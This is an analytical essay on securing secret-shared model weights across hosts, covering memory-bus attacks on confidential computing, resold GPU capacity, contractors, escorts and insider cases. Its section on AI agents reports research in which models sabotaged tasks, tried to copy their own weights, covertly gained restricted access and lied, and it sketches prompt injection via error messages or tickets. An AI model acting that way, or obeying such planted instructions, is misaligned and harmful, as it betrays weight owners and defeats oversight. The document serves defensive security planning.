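### What a technician can do to encrypted memory

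If the host uses confidential computing, a technician could try TEE.fail or a similar attack from 2025. These attacks work because current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the memory-reading device described in *TEE.fail* for less than $1,000 from second-hand equipment, with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

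On an Intel server, the team extracted the key that certifies the machine's attestation reports and could then sign false reports for any machine. They also took an Nvidia attestation from a different computer, presented it as their own, and ran GPU work with no protection.

Another attack, Battering RAM, is cheaper still. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham, puts the hardware cost at under 50 euros. The device makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can use one address to get at data stored under another (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The randomness of a share probably offers less protection here than against TEE.fail, because this attack doesn't depend on recognising repeated values. According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM works only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5.

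The chip makers do not plan to fix this on current processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation, on the same grounds Intel gave for its own products. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change how the processor encrypts memory. A fix would need new hardware, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers waiting for it unrealistic. For now, a host has to rely on the building to keep attackers away from its memory chips.

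*Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for checking private software, accepts this and recommends that nobody with an incentive to cheat should have physical access to the machine. It suggests large clouds as neutral hosts because they guard their data centres tightly and often hide the locations. The advice is sensible for a single machine but works less well for shares, because much of a large cloud can sit in other companies' buildings, as Amazon's leaked documents show. Hiding the locations makes servers harder for thieves to find, but it also stops the owner of the weights from checking whether two hosts have the same landlord.

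Several new schemes certify who is responsible for a machine. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs the unique identifier of each of its processors, and a customer can check the signature during attestation in about five milliseconds. Intel's similar scheme uses a signed statement that a machine belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). Either scheme could stop a thief from using a server at home to pose as a host and obtain a share.

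Neither protects much against a colocation technician. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. In a colocation building, the server belongs to the host and would carry a valid certificate, but a different company holds the emergency key. The owner of the weights therefore also needs to know where the server is. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai describes as a costlier alternative, keeps a registry of processors and their verified locations, and its members sometimes inspect machines in person. If the hosts agreed to take part, the owner could use a registry like this to check that no two shares are in the same building.

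The operator's technician would still need the kernel control that TEE.fail requires, which a colocation operator doesn't normally have because it doesn't run its customers' software. The technician could try to gain that control through the management port or by restarting the server from another drive. A restart would interrupt the service, so the host should notice unless it had just opened a ticket asking for one.

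### Why hosts would move closer together

Hosts that compute on shares have to wait for each other's data, which gives them a reason to move closer together. For their speed tests, Liu and colleagues joined two servers directly by cable. One party supplied a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix, the other a list of 1,024 numbers, and the servers multiplied the two without revealing either. Besides the tenfold gain for secret sharing, the researchers found one of about 4.5 times for garbled circuits, a kind of MPC in which one party sends the other a scrambled version of the whole computation.

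These gains required software changes as well as a faster network. When the researchers first let the network cards bypass the operating system, secret sharing became about four times slower. They had tuned that version to move data in bulk, but secret sharing sends many small messages and spends its time waiting for replies. The tenfold gain came after they rewrote the software to shorten each wait.

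In all of these tests the servers were next to each other, so the results do not show what hosts would lose by using separate buildings. Cable delay is a better guide. Liu and colleagues put it at about one microsecond for 200 metres of optical fibre, similar to the processing time in the network cards. Suppose producing one token takes 10,000 sequential exchanges. This number is invented, but the comparison between distances doesn't depend on it.

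| Distance between hosts | Delay per exchange | Total delay per token |
|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 1 microsecond | 0.01 seconds |
| 10 kilometres | 50 microseconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 100 kilometres | 500 microseconds | 5 seconds |
| 1,000 kilometres | 5 milliseconds | 50 seconds |

Hosts therefore gain a lot by moving to the same neighbourhood, but almost nothing more by then moving into the same building. The cable is also cheap, at about $500 for 150 metres. Hosts are drawn to a single building because someone else has already built it.

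Liu and colleagues describe three models. In the first, wealthy companies each build a small data centre on the same city block. In the second, large cloud companies would build such sites and rent them out, so that a customer could give each cloud one share. This is close to what an owner of model weights would want, but Liu and colleagues knew of no cloud companies that offered it. The third model is for everyone else, and it puts all the parties' servers in one colocation building. Customers can do this today if they accept that the operator has access to every machine.

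### Separate staff, cages and guards

If the hosts were in neighbouring data centres, Liu and colleagues' rule against shared employees would exclude someone like R. Moss, provided it also covers outside repair firms. Hosts inside one colocation building couldn't really follow the rule. The operator could assign different technicians to each host's cage, but the people who manage those technicians and run the badge system would still have power over both cages.

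Their main proposal for colocation is a tamper-proof cage around the server. If sensors detected an intrusion, the server would immediately wipe its memory, lose power or even destroy itself. They leave the design to future work, and some difficulties are easy to foresee.

Wiping the memory protects only the share that is in it at the time. A technician could set off the alarm on purpose, fit a memory-reading device in the few minutes that TEE.fail takes, close the cage and wait for the host to load the share again. To prevent this, the host would have to send someone to inspect the machine after every alarm before reloading anything. Cutting the power also doesn't erase the memory immediately, because memory chips keep their contents for a short time without power, and for longer if chilled.

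Repairs are a different problem, because someone has to be able to switch the sensors off. If remote-hands technicians can do it, the cage doesn't protect against them, but if only the host's own staff can, the host loses most of the convenience of remote hands. False alarms would also cause downtime. If each cage had one a year and each inspection took two days, a scheme that needs all three hosts would be out of service for about six days a year. A 2-of-3 scheme could keep running through a single alarm if its protocol tolerates a missing host.

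Liu and colleagues also suggest that each party post an employee beside its server or hire a guard company. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time jobs once holidays and sickness are included. Three hosts would therefore need about 15 more people working close to the servers. A guard with no key to the rack shouldn't be able to reach a share alone, but a guard who looks away makes tampering by a technician much easier. If the hosts hire the same guard company, they add another shared supplier. The guard also has to recognise tampering, which can look a lot like an ordinary repair to someone who isn't an engineer.

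A cage that only the host can open, with the host's own engineer watching it, would probably stop a lone technician, but it would be less effective against the operator itself, which controls the doors, power and cameras and can wait for a convenient moment. For anything as valuable as frontier model weights, putting the second server in a building down the street with a different operator looks like the better choice. This adds about a microsecond to each exchange and keeps that server out of the first operator's reach. The owner should check the operator's name as well as the address, because colocation companies often run several buildings on one campus and may use the same portal and technicians for all of them.

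## GPU capacity sold on from one provider to another

Knowing who operates each building helps little if the company on the contract doesn't run the servers inside. Cedar, one of the three invented hosts in the earlier example, bought its capacity from Birch, so if an owner signed with both, Birch ran the servers under both contracts. Real cloud companies make similar deals, largely because their customers want more AI chips than any one of them has available.

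### Who runs the machines

The simplest case is a sublease. An AI start-up might reserve a thousand GPUs for three years, need only half of them and rent out the rest. The original operator still repairs the servers and controls their management ports. The start-up may also keep an administrator account on the cluster, and staff at both companies could then access a share stored there.

In a wholesale deal, one cloud company buys a block of capacity from another and sells it under its own name. If the buyer rents "bare metal", meaning servers without the seller's hypervisor, it can install its own software, and the seller's engineers have no ordinary login. If it buys a finished service, the seller's administrators keep control of the operating system. In white-label hosting, the operator runs the whole service and another company supplies only the brand, website and invoices, so the company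 the customer pays may have no staff who have ever touched the servers.

A GPU marketplace lists machines owned by many firms and sometimes by private individuals. Each owner installs the marketplace's software and usually keeps full administrator rights over the machine. The table gives the usual pattern for each arrangement, though contracts differ.

| Arrangement | Administrator rights | Employer of the technicians | What the customer usually learns |
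|---|---|---|---|
| Sublease | New user, often alongside the first tenant | Original operator | Often the operator's name, because logins may go through its systems |
| Wholesale | Reselling cloud on bare metal, otherwise the operator | Operator | The reseller's name and a region |
| White label | Operator | Operator | The brand |
| Marketplace | Machine's owner, plus the marketplace through its software | Machine's owner | Chip, price, rough location, sometimes the owner's name |

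When two shares are on machines rented through the same marketplace, its engineers can push software to both, even if the machines belong to unrelated firms. An owner who picks two sellers from the same marketplace should therefore list the marketplace's engineers under both hosts in the table of insiders.

Resale also makes a share less secure even when its host has no overlap with the other hosts. The reseller and the operator may both be able to read the share, although the owner has negotiated with only one of them. If an attacker has an independent 2% chance of compromising each company, the chance that the attacker obtains the share is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%.

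### CoreWeave, Google and OpenAI

The clearest public example involves CoreWeave, a US company that specialises in renting out Nvidia GPUs. Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025) describes the arrangement, citing unnamed sources. CoreWeave, Google and OpenAI declined to comment.

The first company in the chain is the one that owns the building. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, the company ran 43 data centres at the end of 2025 in space that it leases or licenses from others, and it does "not control the operation of these third-party facilities". It was only beginning to develop its own buildings, through a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey. CoreWeave puts its servers in the leased or licensed space and rents them out, often as bare metal.

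Google became a CoreWeave customer in early 2025. Under the deal that Reuters describes, CoreWeave supplies capacity to Google's cloud unit, which sells it to OpenAI together with some of Google's own. Reuters' *OpenAI to tap Google in unprecedented cloud service deal despite AI rivalry* reports that Google's finance chief told analysts in April that the company could not meet its cloud customers' demand. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive data-centre supplier until January, and Google and OpenAI finalised their agreement in May.

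OpenAI also buys from CoreWeave directly. It signed a contract worth up to $11.9 billion in March 2025, then added up to $4 billion in May and $6.5 billion in September. CoreWeave (2025) puts the total at about $22.4 billion. If the Google deal went ahead as Reuters described it, OpenAI pays for CoreWeave's machines both directly and through Google.

The division of work in the direct deal is partly public because CoreWeave filed the contract with the US securities regulator. Under its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, CoreWeave provides bare-metal servers, and OpenAI alone is responsible for the software environment it runs on them. When hardware breaks, OpenAI opens a ticket and CoreWeave provides "smarthands", another name for remote hands. CoreWeave also promises not to look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it. No comparable document is public for the capacity that goes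 through Google. Google probably installs its own software so that customers see its usual service, and CoreWeave presumably still does the repairs.

### How both shares could reach one operator

No one has reported that two shares of a model have ended up with the same provider through resold GPU capacity. The following is an inference from the deals above about what could happen.

Suppose an owner splits a model into two shares, both needed to recover the weights, and contracts with Google to host one and CoreWeave to host the other. The two companies compete, and neither has an obvious reason to help the other steal. If Google has no free GPUs of the right type in the right region, it may put its share on a cluster that it rents from CoreWeave. CoreWeave puts the other share on servers it has kept for direct customers, perhaps in the same building, so it now hosts both. Neither company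 has broken a promise, and possibly nobody at either one knows that the two jobs use shares of the same model.

A CoreWeave technician could now open both servers. Placing them in different buildings would prevent this, but might not stop the engineers who manage the machines remotely. CoreWeave manages servers, racks and the whole fleet through a single system, Mission Control, so someone with broad rights in it might reach machines at many sites. Whether the servers Google rents are connected to it is not public. If Google runs its own software on them, CoreWeave's staff could not log in to the server holding the first share and would need to use the management port or attack the hardware.

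To see how much this could matter, suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising each company and that compromising CoreWeave yields everything on its machines. With separate operators, the attacker gets both shares with a probability of 0.02² = 0.0004. With both on CoreWeave's servers, the probability is 0.02, or 50 times higher. The owner doesn't know which case applies. If *f* is the chance that Google uses CoreWeave's machines for its share, the overall risk is

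$$P = 0.02f + 0.0004(1-f).$$

Even at *f* = 5%, this is about 0.0014, roughly three and a half times what the owner expected. These inputs are all invented, and the real *f* may be much smaller, but a small chance of overlap can add more risk than the case the owner planned for.

Adding Microsoft and moving to a 2-of-3 scheme might make the weights less secure, because two of the three companies the owner would have contracts with buy capacity from the third.

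CoreWeave uses only Nvidia GPUs, while Google also designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). An owner whose MPC software runs on TPUs could request them from Google, which would make the software much less likely to run on CoreWeave's servers. This protection depends on what CoreWeave currently buys, and it could end without notice if Google started placing TPUs with other operators.

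### How much capacity changes hands

Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 (roughly $3.4 billion of $5.1 billion). This is an upper limit on how much Microsoft could have resold, since the annual report does not separate capacity for Microsoft's customers from capacity for Microsoft's own products. Either way, a contract with Microsoft is weak evidence that Microsoft runs the machine.

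CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports that its largest customer provided 45% of revenue from January to March, down from 72% a year earlier, and that another provided 20%. The filing names neither, although the larger is very likely Microsoft. Total revenue more than doubled over that year, so the largest customer's spending still rose by about a third, from some $710 million to $935 million.

The same filing lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as key competitors and states that some of them are also customers. CoreWeave is not the only such supplier. Peers reports in *AWS Joins OpenAI Club* on deals in which Microsoft gets capacity from Lambda and the Australian company Iren, and Amazon's cloud unit gets it from Cipher Mining. An owner who avoids CoreWeave could therefore have the same problem with a much less familiar supplier.

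CoreWeave states in its annual report that nine of the ten leading model providers use its cloud, but it doesn't list them or explain how it chose the ten. Its public deals make the claim plausible. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta were already customers when Anthropic signed what CoreWeave's chief executive called a "multibillion-dollar contract". Technology Magazine's *CoreWeave Becomes the Backbone for Leading AI Developers* puts Meta's latest order at about $21 billion. CoreWeave had 51 active data centres by the middle of 2026 (CoreWeave, 2026).

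AI developers also rent from one another. Google sells computing power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, while its DeepMind unit builds models that compete with theirs. A rival's weights would be more useful to such a host than to a company that only rents out machines. But Reuters notes that Google presents its cloud as neutral ground for AI start-ups, and it would lose much of that business if customers caught it stealing. That risk deters Google more than it deters an employee who wants to take a competitor's model to their next job.

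The customer on a given machine can also change. According to its quarterly filing, CoreWeave has the right to resell some of the capacity that customers have committed to buy. Until 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's other customers leave unused, under an agreement worth $6.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). On a bare-metal server, an earlier tenant may have had enough control to tamper with the management controller, so the owner of a share should ask what the operator checks between tenants.

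### What a contract could require

CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta are public in redacted form. They show the terms some of the largest customers have obtained, though nobody drafted them with secret sharing in mind.

OpenAI may not rent out or resell CoreWeave's service unless CoreWeave agrees, and CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta requires Meta to get written approval before renting or leasing it out. These clauses let CoreWeave control who uses its machines, but they do much less to help a customer learn whose machines it is using. The OpenAI contract bars CoreWeave from reselling OpenAI's software environment or data, but it defines CoreWeave's systems to include equipment used by CoreWeave's affiliates and subcontractors, so CoreWeave could apparently meet its obligations partly with another company's hardware.

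The Meta contract looks somewhat stricter on this point. It allows CoreWeave to pass Meta's data to "approved subcontractors" that need it to provide the service, which suggests that someone, probably Meta, has to approve them. The same definition also covers contractors and contingent workers, but "approved" applies only to subcontractors.

A contract clause that names the site would prevent a host from moving a share without asking. The OpenAI contract similarly bars CoreWeave from changing technical specifications without OpenAI's written consent, but it allows like-for-like substitutions that don't reduce security, performance or availability. A different building with the same GPUs could arguably qualify as such a substitution, so an owner of secret-shared weights would want the contract to require consent for any change of address, server operator or maintenance firm.

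Requirements to give notice of a change are harder to find in these documents. CoreWeave must tell OpenAI if an intruder gets into a subcontractor's facility that is associated with OpenAI's confidential information. Such a requirement would have helped NordVPN, but it applies only after a break-in. An owner needs to hear about a new operator before the share moves, with enough time to refuse or to place the share elsewhere.

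The company named on a contract can also change while the machines stay where they are. A loan document republished by Boardroom Alpha shows that CoreWeave assigned part of its March 2025 agreement with OpenAI, labelled "Phoenix 1", to a co-borrower on the loan. The co-borrower is probably a CoreWeave subsidiary, with the same people running the servers, but an owner comparing names on contracts could mistake it for an independent host. More such transfers may follow. CoreWeave's finance chief said in November 2026, when some of the company's bonds were yielding over 16%, that it would tie new debt to sets of contracts (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). But quarterly revenue had grown by 168%, so a collapse wasn't imminent. If an operator did fail, its lenders or a buyer could take control of the servers, and the contract should define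 that as a change of operator.

None of these terms deals with overlap directly, because each contract covers one host. Google could promise to name its suppliers, but CoreWeave may owe Google confidentiality and be unable to tell the owner that it supplies Google. The owner could instead give every host a list of companies that must not own, operate or maintain the machine holding its share. The list would have to include the other hosts, so each host would learn where the remaining shares might be. Adding a dozen providers that hold no shares would hide which companies are hosts, but would also rule out more capacity.

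Hosts may refuse such a clause. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reports that CoreWeave has a backlog of $104 billion, and a supplier with that much demand has little need to accept unusual terms from a small customer. OpenAI could negotiate its own contract because it was spending billions, but someone renting a few servers through a marketplace normally has to accept the standard terms. Even with the clause, a large owner would need a right to inspect the machines, because a host can be wrong about its own suppliers and damages paid after a theft would not make the weights secret again.

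## Maintenance contractors, staffing firms and remote support engineers

Even a host that owns its building and runs its own servers relies on people who work for someone else. A property company may service the cooling, the server's manufacturer may replace failed GPUs, and a staffing agency may supply half the night shift. These suppliers rarely appear in the host's contract with the owner of the weights.

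### Who works on the machines

| Worker | What they normally handle | How they get access | Usual supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility-management engineer | Power, cooling, fire protection | Long-term badge | Light, after the first weeks |
| Vendor's field engineer | Server parts, firmware, sometimes the management port | Day badge for a specific job | An escort in the room |
| Managed-service administrator | Operating systems, networks, backups | Permanent remote account | Logs, often the provider's own |
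| Remote support engineer | Whatever the fault requires | Temporary account or shared screen | An employee of the host, or a recording |

Large property-services companies such as CBRE and JLL manage data-centre facilities for many owners. Their engineers mostly work in plant rooms, away from the servers, so most of them should have an empty row in the owner's table of insiders. But liquid cooling has brought some of them closer to the hardware, because many AI servers now have coolant pipes running into the rack, and a technician looking for a leak may have to open the rack.

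When a part fails, the host reports the fault, and the vendor ships a replacement and sends a field engineer. The vendor gives the engineer's name to the building's security desk, which checks the engineer's identity on arrival. Someone from the host, or a remote-hands technician, should then stay with the engineer until the engineer leaves. The engineer opens the server, which gives the physical access that an attack like TEE.fail requires, and may also log in to the management controller to run tests. Failed parts usually go back to the vendor, but many customers pay extra to keep failed disks because they can still contain readable data.

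Managed-service providers administer other companies' computers remotely. Their staff often have permanent accounts that let them install software and read memory, so a provider that administers two hosts' computers may be able to read both shares without sending anyone to either building. Remote support engineers at software and cloud companies can get similar access temporarily.

A staffing agency can supply people for any of these jobs. Using one adds no new kind of access, but the agency often does the first background check and may be the only company that knows where else the person works.

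### Why competing hosts use the same firms

A host often has too little work to employ its own specialists. Suppose a host has 1,000 servers and 5% of them need a vendor's engineer in a given year. At three hours each, those 50 visits take 150 hours, less than a tenth of a full-time job. The vendor can keep a team busy only by sending the same people to many customers in the same city. Warranties add to the overlap, since they often require the vendor's own engineers or ones it has authorised.

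If the vendor has eight engineers in the city and assigns them at random, a given engineer has a (7/8)<sup>50</sup> chance, or about 1 in 800, of making none of a host's 50 visits that year. After a year, nearly everyone on the team will have worked at both of two such hosts. Far fewer will have opened a server that holds a share. If the share is on 20 of the 1,000 servers at each host, those 20 need about one visit a year in total, and the chance that the same engineer makes that visit at both hosts is 1 in 8. An engineer who came to repair another server could still open one of the 20, and the escort is the main protection against that.

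### Microsoft's digital escorts

Escorting an outside engineer is useful only if the escort can tell maintenance from tampering. In July 2025 the US news organisation ProPublica revealed that engineers in China had helped to maintain Microsoft's cloud systems for the US Defense Department for nearly a decade, supervised by people who often couldn't tell the difference. The department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen or permanent resident. Microsoft had large engineering teams in China, India and the European Union, so it hired Americans with security clearances, whom it called digital escorts, to enter commands for them.

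When a government system needed a repair or an update, the engineer and the escort met in an online chat. The engineer briefly explained the job and sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the system. These systems held the government's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations.

The staffing firm Insight Global supplied some of the escorts. ProPublica found that it advertised the job at $18 to $28 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement and most technical skills only "nice to have". Most of the more than 100 people ProPublica's reporters traced through LinkedIn had recently left the military and already had clearances. One escort said they and their colleagues were "flying blind". The project manager for a round of hiring in about 2016 had warned Microsoft that people paid so little might not have the "right eyes"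 for the work.

Microsoft said in its defence that its foreign engineers had no direct access and that the escorts had specific training. It also had an internal process called Lockbox for reviewing requests, according to ProPublica, and it kept logs. Pradeep Nair, a former vice-president who helped develop the system, considered the remaining risk minimal. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on it, was less confident. He said that if a script had an innocent name but did something malicious, the escorts would have no idea. The logs would show that an escort had run the script, but someone qualified would still have to read the script itself.

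Microsoft also said that it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it. ProPublica later obtained the 125-page security plan, dated 28 February 2025, that Microsoft submitted to the department. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft explained that a screened operator accompanies any unscreened person who asks for access. The plan did not mention China, that the unscreened people could be foreign engineers working abroad, or that a staffing company might employ the operator.

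The department's IT agency accepted the plan. One of its press officers later asked more than three dozen colleagues about digital escorts, and none knew of them. Microsoft had shown the process to Kratos, the outside company that assessed its security, but not directly to federal officials. Microsoft paid for those assessments, though Kratos strongly denies that this affects its judgement.

An owner of model weights could miss the same thing, because a host can truthfully answer that it escorts all unscreened workers. The owner also needs to ask who employs the escorts, whom they escort, and whether the escorts or those workers do the same job for another host. ProPublica's reporters worked out how the system operated from a job advert, LinkedIn profiles and Microsoft's patents, none of which required access to a contract.

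Within days of the story, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud. It had a similar arrangement for a separate government cloud, whose customers included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and it suggested to ProPublica that it would end that one too. ProPublica reported that in August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern, ordered an outside audit and began investigating whether the engineers had put anything into the code.

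In September, the Pentagon issued rules that allow only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud systems and require their escorts to be technically qualified in the system concerned. Cloud companies must also log the identities and countries of origin of workers and escorts, along with the commands and any changed settings, according to ProPublica. ProPublica also reported that a law President Trump signed in December 2025 requires the department to bar individuals from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access. The ban on indirect access matters because Microsoft had defended the use of escorts by saying its engineers had no direct access.

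No one has publicly shown that an engineer used an escort to sabotage a system or steal data. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, since many escorts could not have recognised an attack. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked in December 2025 how the investigation was going.

The new rules protect the Defense Department, and an AI company that rents ordinary commercial servers would have to negotiate its own protections. Assurances from other cloud companies also cover only government customers. Amazon and Oracle told ProPublica that they use no support staff in China for US federal customers, and Google said that its government business has no digital escorts.

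### How much an escort reduces the risk

Suppose one remote engineer supports all three hosts in a scheme that needs every share. Each host has its own escort, who stops a malicious command with probability *c*. If the engineer tries to steal all three shares, the chance of success is

$$(1-c)^3.$$

This is about 73% if escorts notice one attack in ten, so they hardly help, but it falls to 0.1% if they notice nine in ten. The Pentagon's requirement for technical skill could therefore make a very large difference, although nobody has published a measurement of *c*.

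The calculation assumes that the escorts make independent mistakes. If one agency trains all three with the same checklist, a command that gets past the first will probably get past the others, and the 0.1% rises back towards 10%. An owner should count an engineer with unqualified escorts as one person in the minimum insider set, even though two people take part in every session. The escort also needs a row in the table, because they could paste in their own commands as well as the engineer's.

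### The Akhter brothers

Microsoft's escorts had passed a security screening. Opexus, however, gave administrator access to twin brothers who had been convicted of conspiring to hack the State Department. The Washington company supplies software to more than 45 US government agencies.

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter pleaded guilty in June 2015 to crimes they committed partly while working as contractors. The US Department of Justice's *Twin Brothers Sentenced for Wire Fraud* describes how Sohaib tried to hide a device behind a wall in a State Department building to give himself lasting remote access, but broke it while installing it. Muneeb got 39 months in prison and Sohaib got 24.

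Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. Both passed background checks that covered the previous seven years; their guilty pleas were more than eight years old. CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* points out that a web search for either name would have found the case. Opexus accepted that it should have looked harder and extended its standard check to ten years. A ten-year check would have found both brothers' convictions when they were hired, but it would miss them now, at least if the ten years run from the guilty plea.

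The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an Opexus customer that insures US bank deposits, discovered the convictions through its own check, which it required before Sohaib could work with its inspector general. *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Claims Journal, reports that the agency then warned Opexus about both brothers. By then Muneeb had worked at Opexus for more than a year. Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that his clearances would come through, and moved him from task to task when they did not.

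Opexus fired the brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed. At about 4:50 p.m. the company disabled Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection, but Muneeb's access still worked. At 4:56 he blocked other users from a government database and issued a command to delete it. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases. He also asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs, and that evening he copied 1,805 Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) files to a USB drive. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, instead counted more than 30 deleted databases and found that the deletions began during the meeting.

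Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on 15 April 2026. A jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* gave his sentencing date as 9 September and his maximum sentence as 21 years. However, as updated in July, the department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, listed only a hearing on 16 December 2026 and didn't specify which brother it was for. No sentence for either brother was public by early December.

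Some of the 45 agencies kept their data on Opexus's servers in Ashburn, Virginia, while others ran the software on their own servers, so the brothers may not have been able to reach every agency's data. An owner of secret-shared weights should likewise find out where a supplier's administrators can log in, because the supplier's number of customers alone is a poor measure of their access.

The deletions were easy to notice because they took down two systems that agencies relied on, but the copying was much harder to notice. Mandiant found no malicious activity by the brothers beyond this incident, yet evidence at Sohaib's trial showed that 17 days before they lost their jobs, he had looked up a complainant's password in the EEOC database and given it to Muneeb. Muneeb also took about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network, according to the indictment. Someone who copied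 a share without deleting anything might never prompt an investigation.

A shared administrator can also delete enough shares that the weights can't be rebuilt from the rest. In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, this takes *n* − *k* + 1 deletions, which is two in a 2-of-3 scheme and one in a 3-of-3 scheme. The owner can start again from another copy if it kept one.

Opexus fired both brothers in the same meeting, but it cut off one's access and missed the other's. The chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2026) asked why it hadn't ended both men's access at once. Ending access is harder when a contractor works at three hosts, because the agency that dismisses the contractor has to notify three companies, and each has to close its own accounts. If each host closes them on time in 95% of cases, independently of the others, about 14% of departures leave at least one account open. One open account may expose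 only one share, but if the agency forgets to send the notices, all three accounts could stay open.

### Cloud Hopper

Hackers can gain a contractor's access without recruiting the contractor. In the Cloud Hopper campaign, which PwC and BAE Systems described in 2017, hackers broke into managed-service providers to reach the providers' clients. In 2018, US prosecutors charged two Chinese men over the campaign and accused them of working with China's Ministry of State Security.

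The hackers sent a provider's employees emails with malicious attachments and used the access they gained to steal administrators' passwords. They could then enter clients' networks through the connections the provider used for maintenance. They often sent stolen files out through the provider's network too, where the traffic attracted less attention. Prosecutors said the affected clients were in at least 12 countries. Reuters reported in 2019 that the hackers had reached eight large technology-service companies, including Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM and Fujitsu. It also reported that some providers had withheld information from their clients because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity.

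If two hosts of secret-shared weights had used the same provider, one stolen password might have given thieves access to both. A share of several terabytes would have been harder to move unnoticed than documents, but the thieves would have had more time because the provider stayed silent.

Login security has improved since then, which makes this method harder, but a provider still needs access to each client's systems. It could limit what a thief could do with one administrator's password by giving each host a separate team with its own accounts and laptops. The owner would then need to check who administers the provider's internal network, because those people may be able to reach every team.

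### AI agents as shared administrators

AI agents can now do some of a system administrator's work, such as reading logs, running commands and installing updates. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) argues that organisations should treat such agents as potential insiders. The paper focuses on the US government and defines insider risk by two conditions, that someone has authorised access and that they do harm with it, deliberately or not. An AI model with access to sensitive systems can meet both. But most of the official rules were written when all insiders were human, and they refer to "a person" or "personnel".

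Most of Pistillo and colleagues' evidence for harmful behaviour comes from research tests in which models have sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights, covertly gained access to restricted tools and lied about what they had done. They acknowledge that a model that does this in an adversarial test won't necessarily do it once deployed. They also count ordinary mistakes as a risk, since these can happen whatever the model is trying to do.

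The risk from an AI model that works for a host has been called "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff. For a single host, the comparison is a reasonable guide to what needs controlling. It fails when several hosts use the same AI model, because a contractor can work at only a few companies at a time, while any number of companies can run copies of one model, and those copies tend to react to the same input in similar ways. The owner of the secret-shared weights should therefore give the AI worker a single row in the table of insiders, with a mark under every host where it can read the share.

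An attacker might exploit this by hiding instructions in something the agents read, such as an error message or a support ticket. Suppose the trick has a 2% chance of working at the first host and, if it works there, an 80% chance at each of the other two. The chance of getting all three shares is

$$0.02 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.0128,$$

or about 1 in 80. With three unrelated agents that each have a 2% chance of falling for it, the figure is 1 in 125,000. These inputs are invented, and the gap would be smaller if the hosts gave their agents very different tools and instructions. Using models from different developers would also help, but probably by less than the second figure implies, because instructions that fool one model sometimes fool others.

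Theft by a misaligned model acting alone seems harder, because the copies at different hosts have no common memory and would need to send their shares to the same place. An outside attacker can include the destination in the hidden instructions. The hosts could make the problem worse by choosing the model whose weights they hold as their agent, since an agent with access to enough shares could then copy itself.

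If the agents run on the developer's servers, the developer is another shared supplier, much like a managed-service provider. Its staff may be able to see the commands passing between the model and each host, and an update could change the model's behaviour at every host on the same day.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and adding controls that hold even if a model tries to cause harm. A host could also make a person approve each command, but an approver who can't judge the commands would have the same problem as Microsoft's digital escorts. Narrow permissions look more dependable. An agent that can read temperatures and open repair tickets, but can't read memory or install software, can't reach the share directly.

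## Staff who move from one provider to another

A technician who spends two years at one host and then moves to another could copy a share at each, yet never have more than one mark at a time in the owner's table of insiders. Hosts tend to hire from one another because they need the same uncommon skills. The danger depends on whether the technician takes along knowledge of the old host's systems, a login that still works or a copy of the share. The old host can cancel the login, but it can't erase what the technician remembers or get back a copy kept at home.

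### Knowledge of the systems

Paige Thompson worked as a systems engineer at Amazon from 2015 to 2016, according to her online résumé, which GeekWire reported on. She worked on S3, the company's cloud storage service. More than two years after leaving, she began breaking into the accounts of Amazon's cloud customers. *USA v. Thompson* (2025), a Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling on her sentence, describes a script that scanned millions of public internet addresses for weaknesses. She collected credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30, including personal information on 98 million Americans from the bank Capital One.

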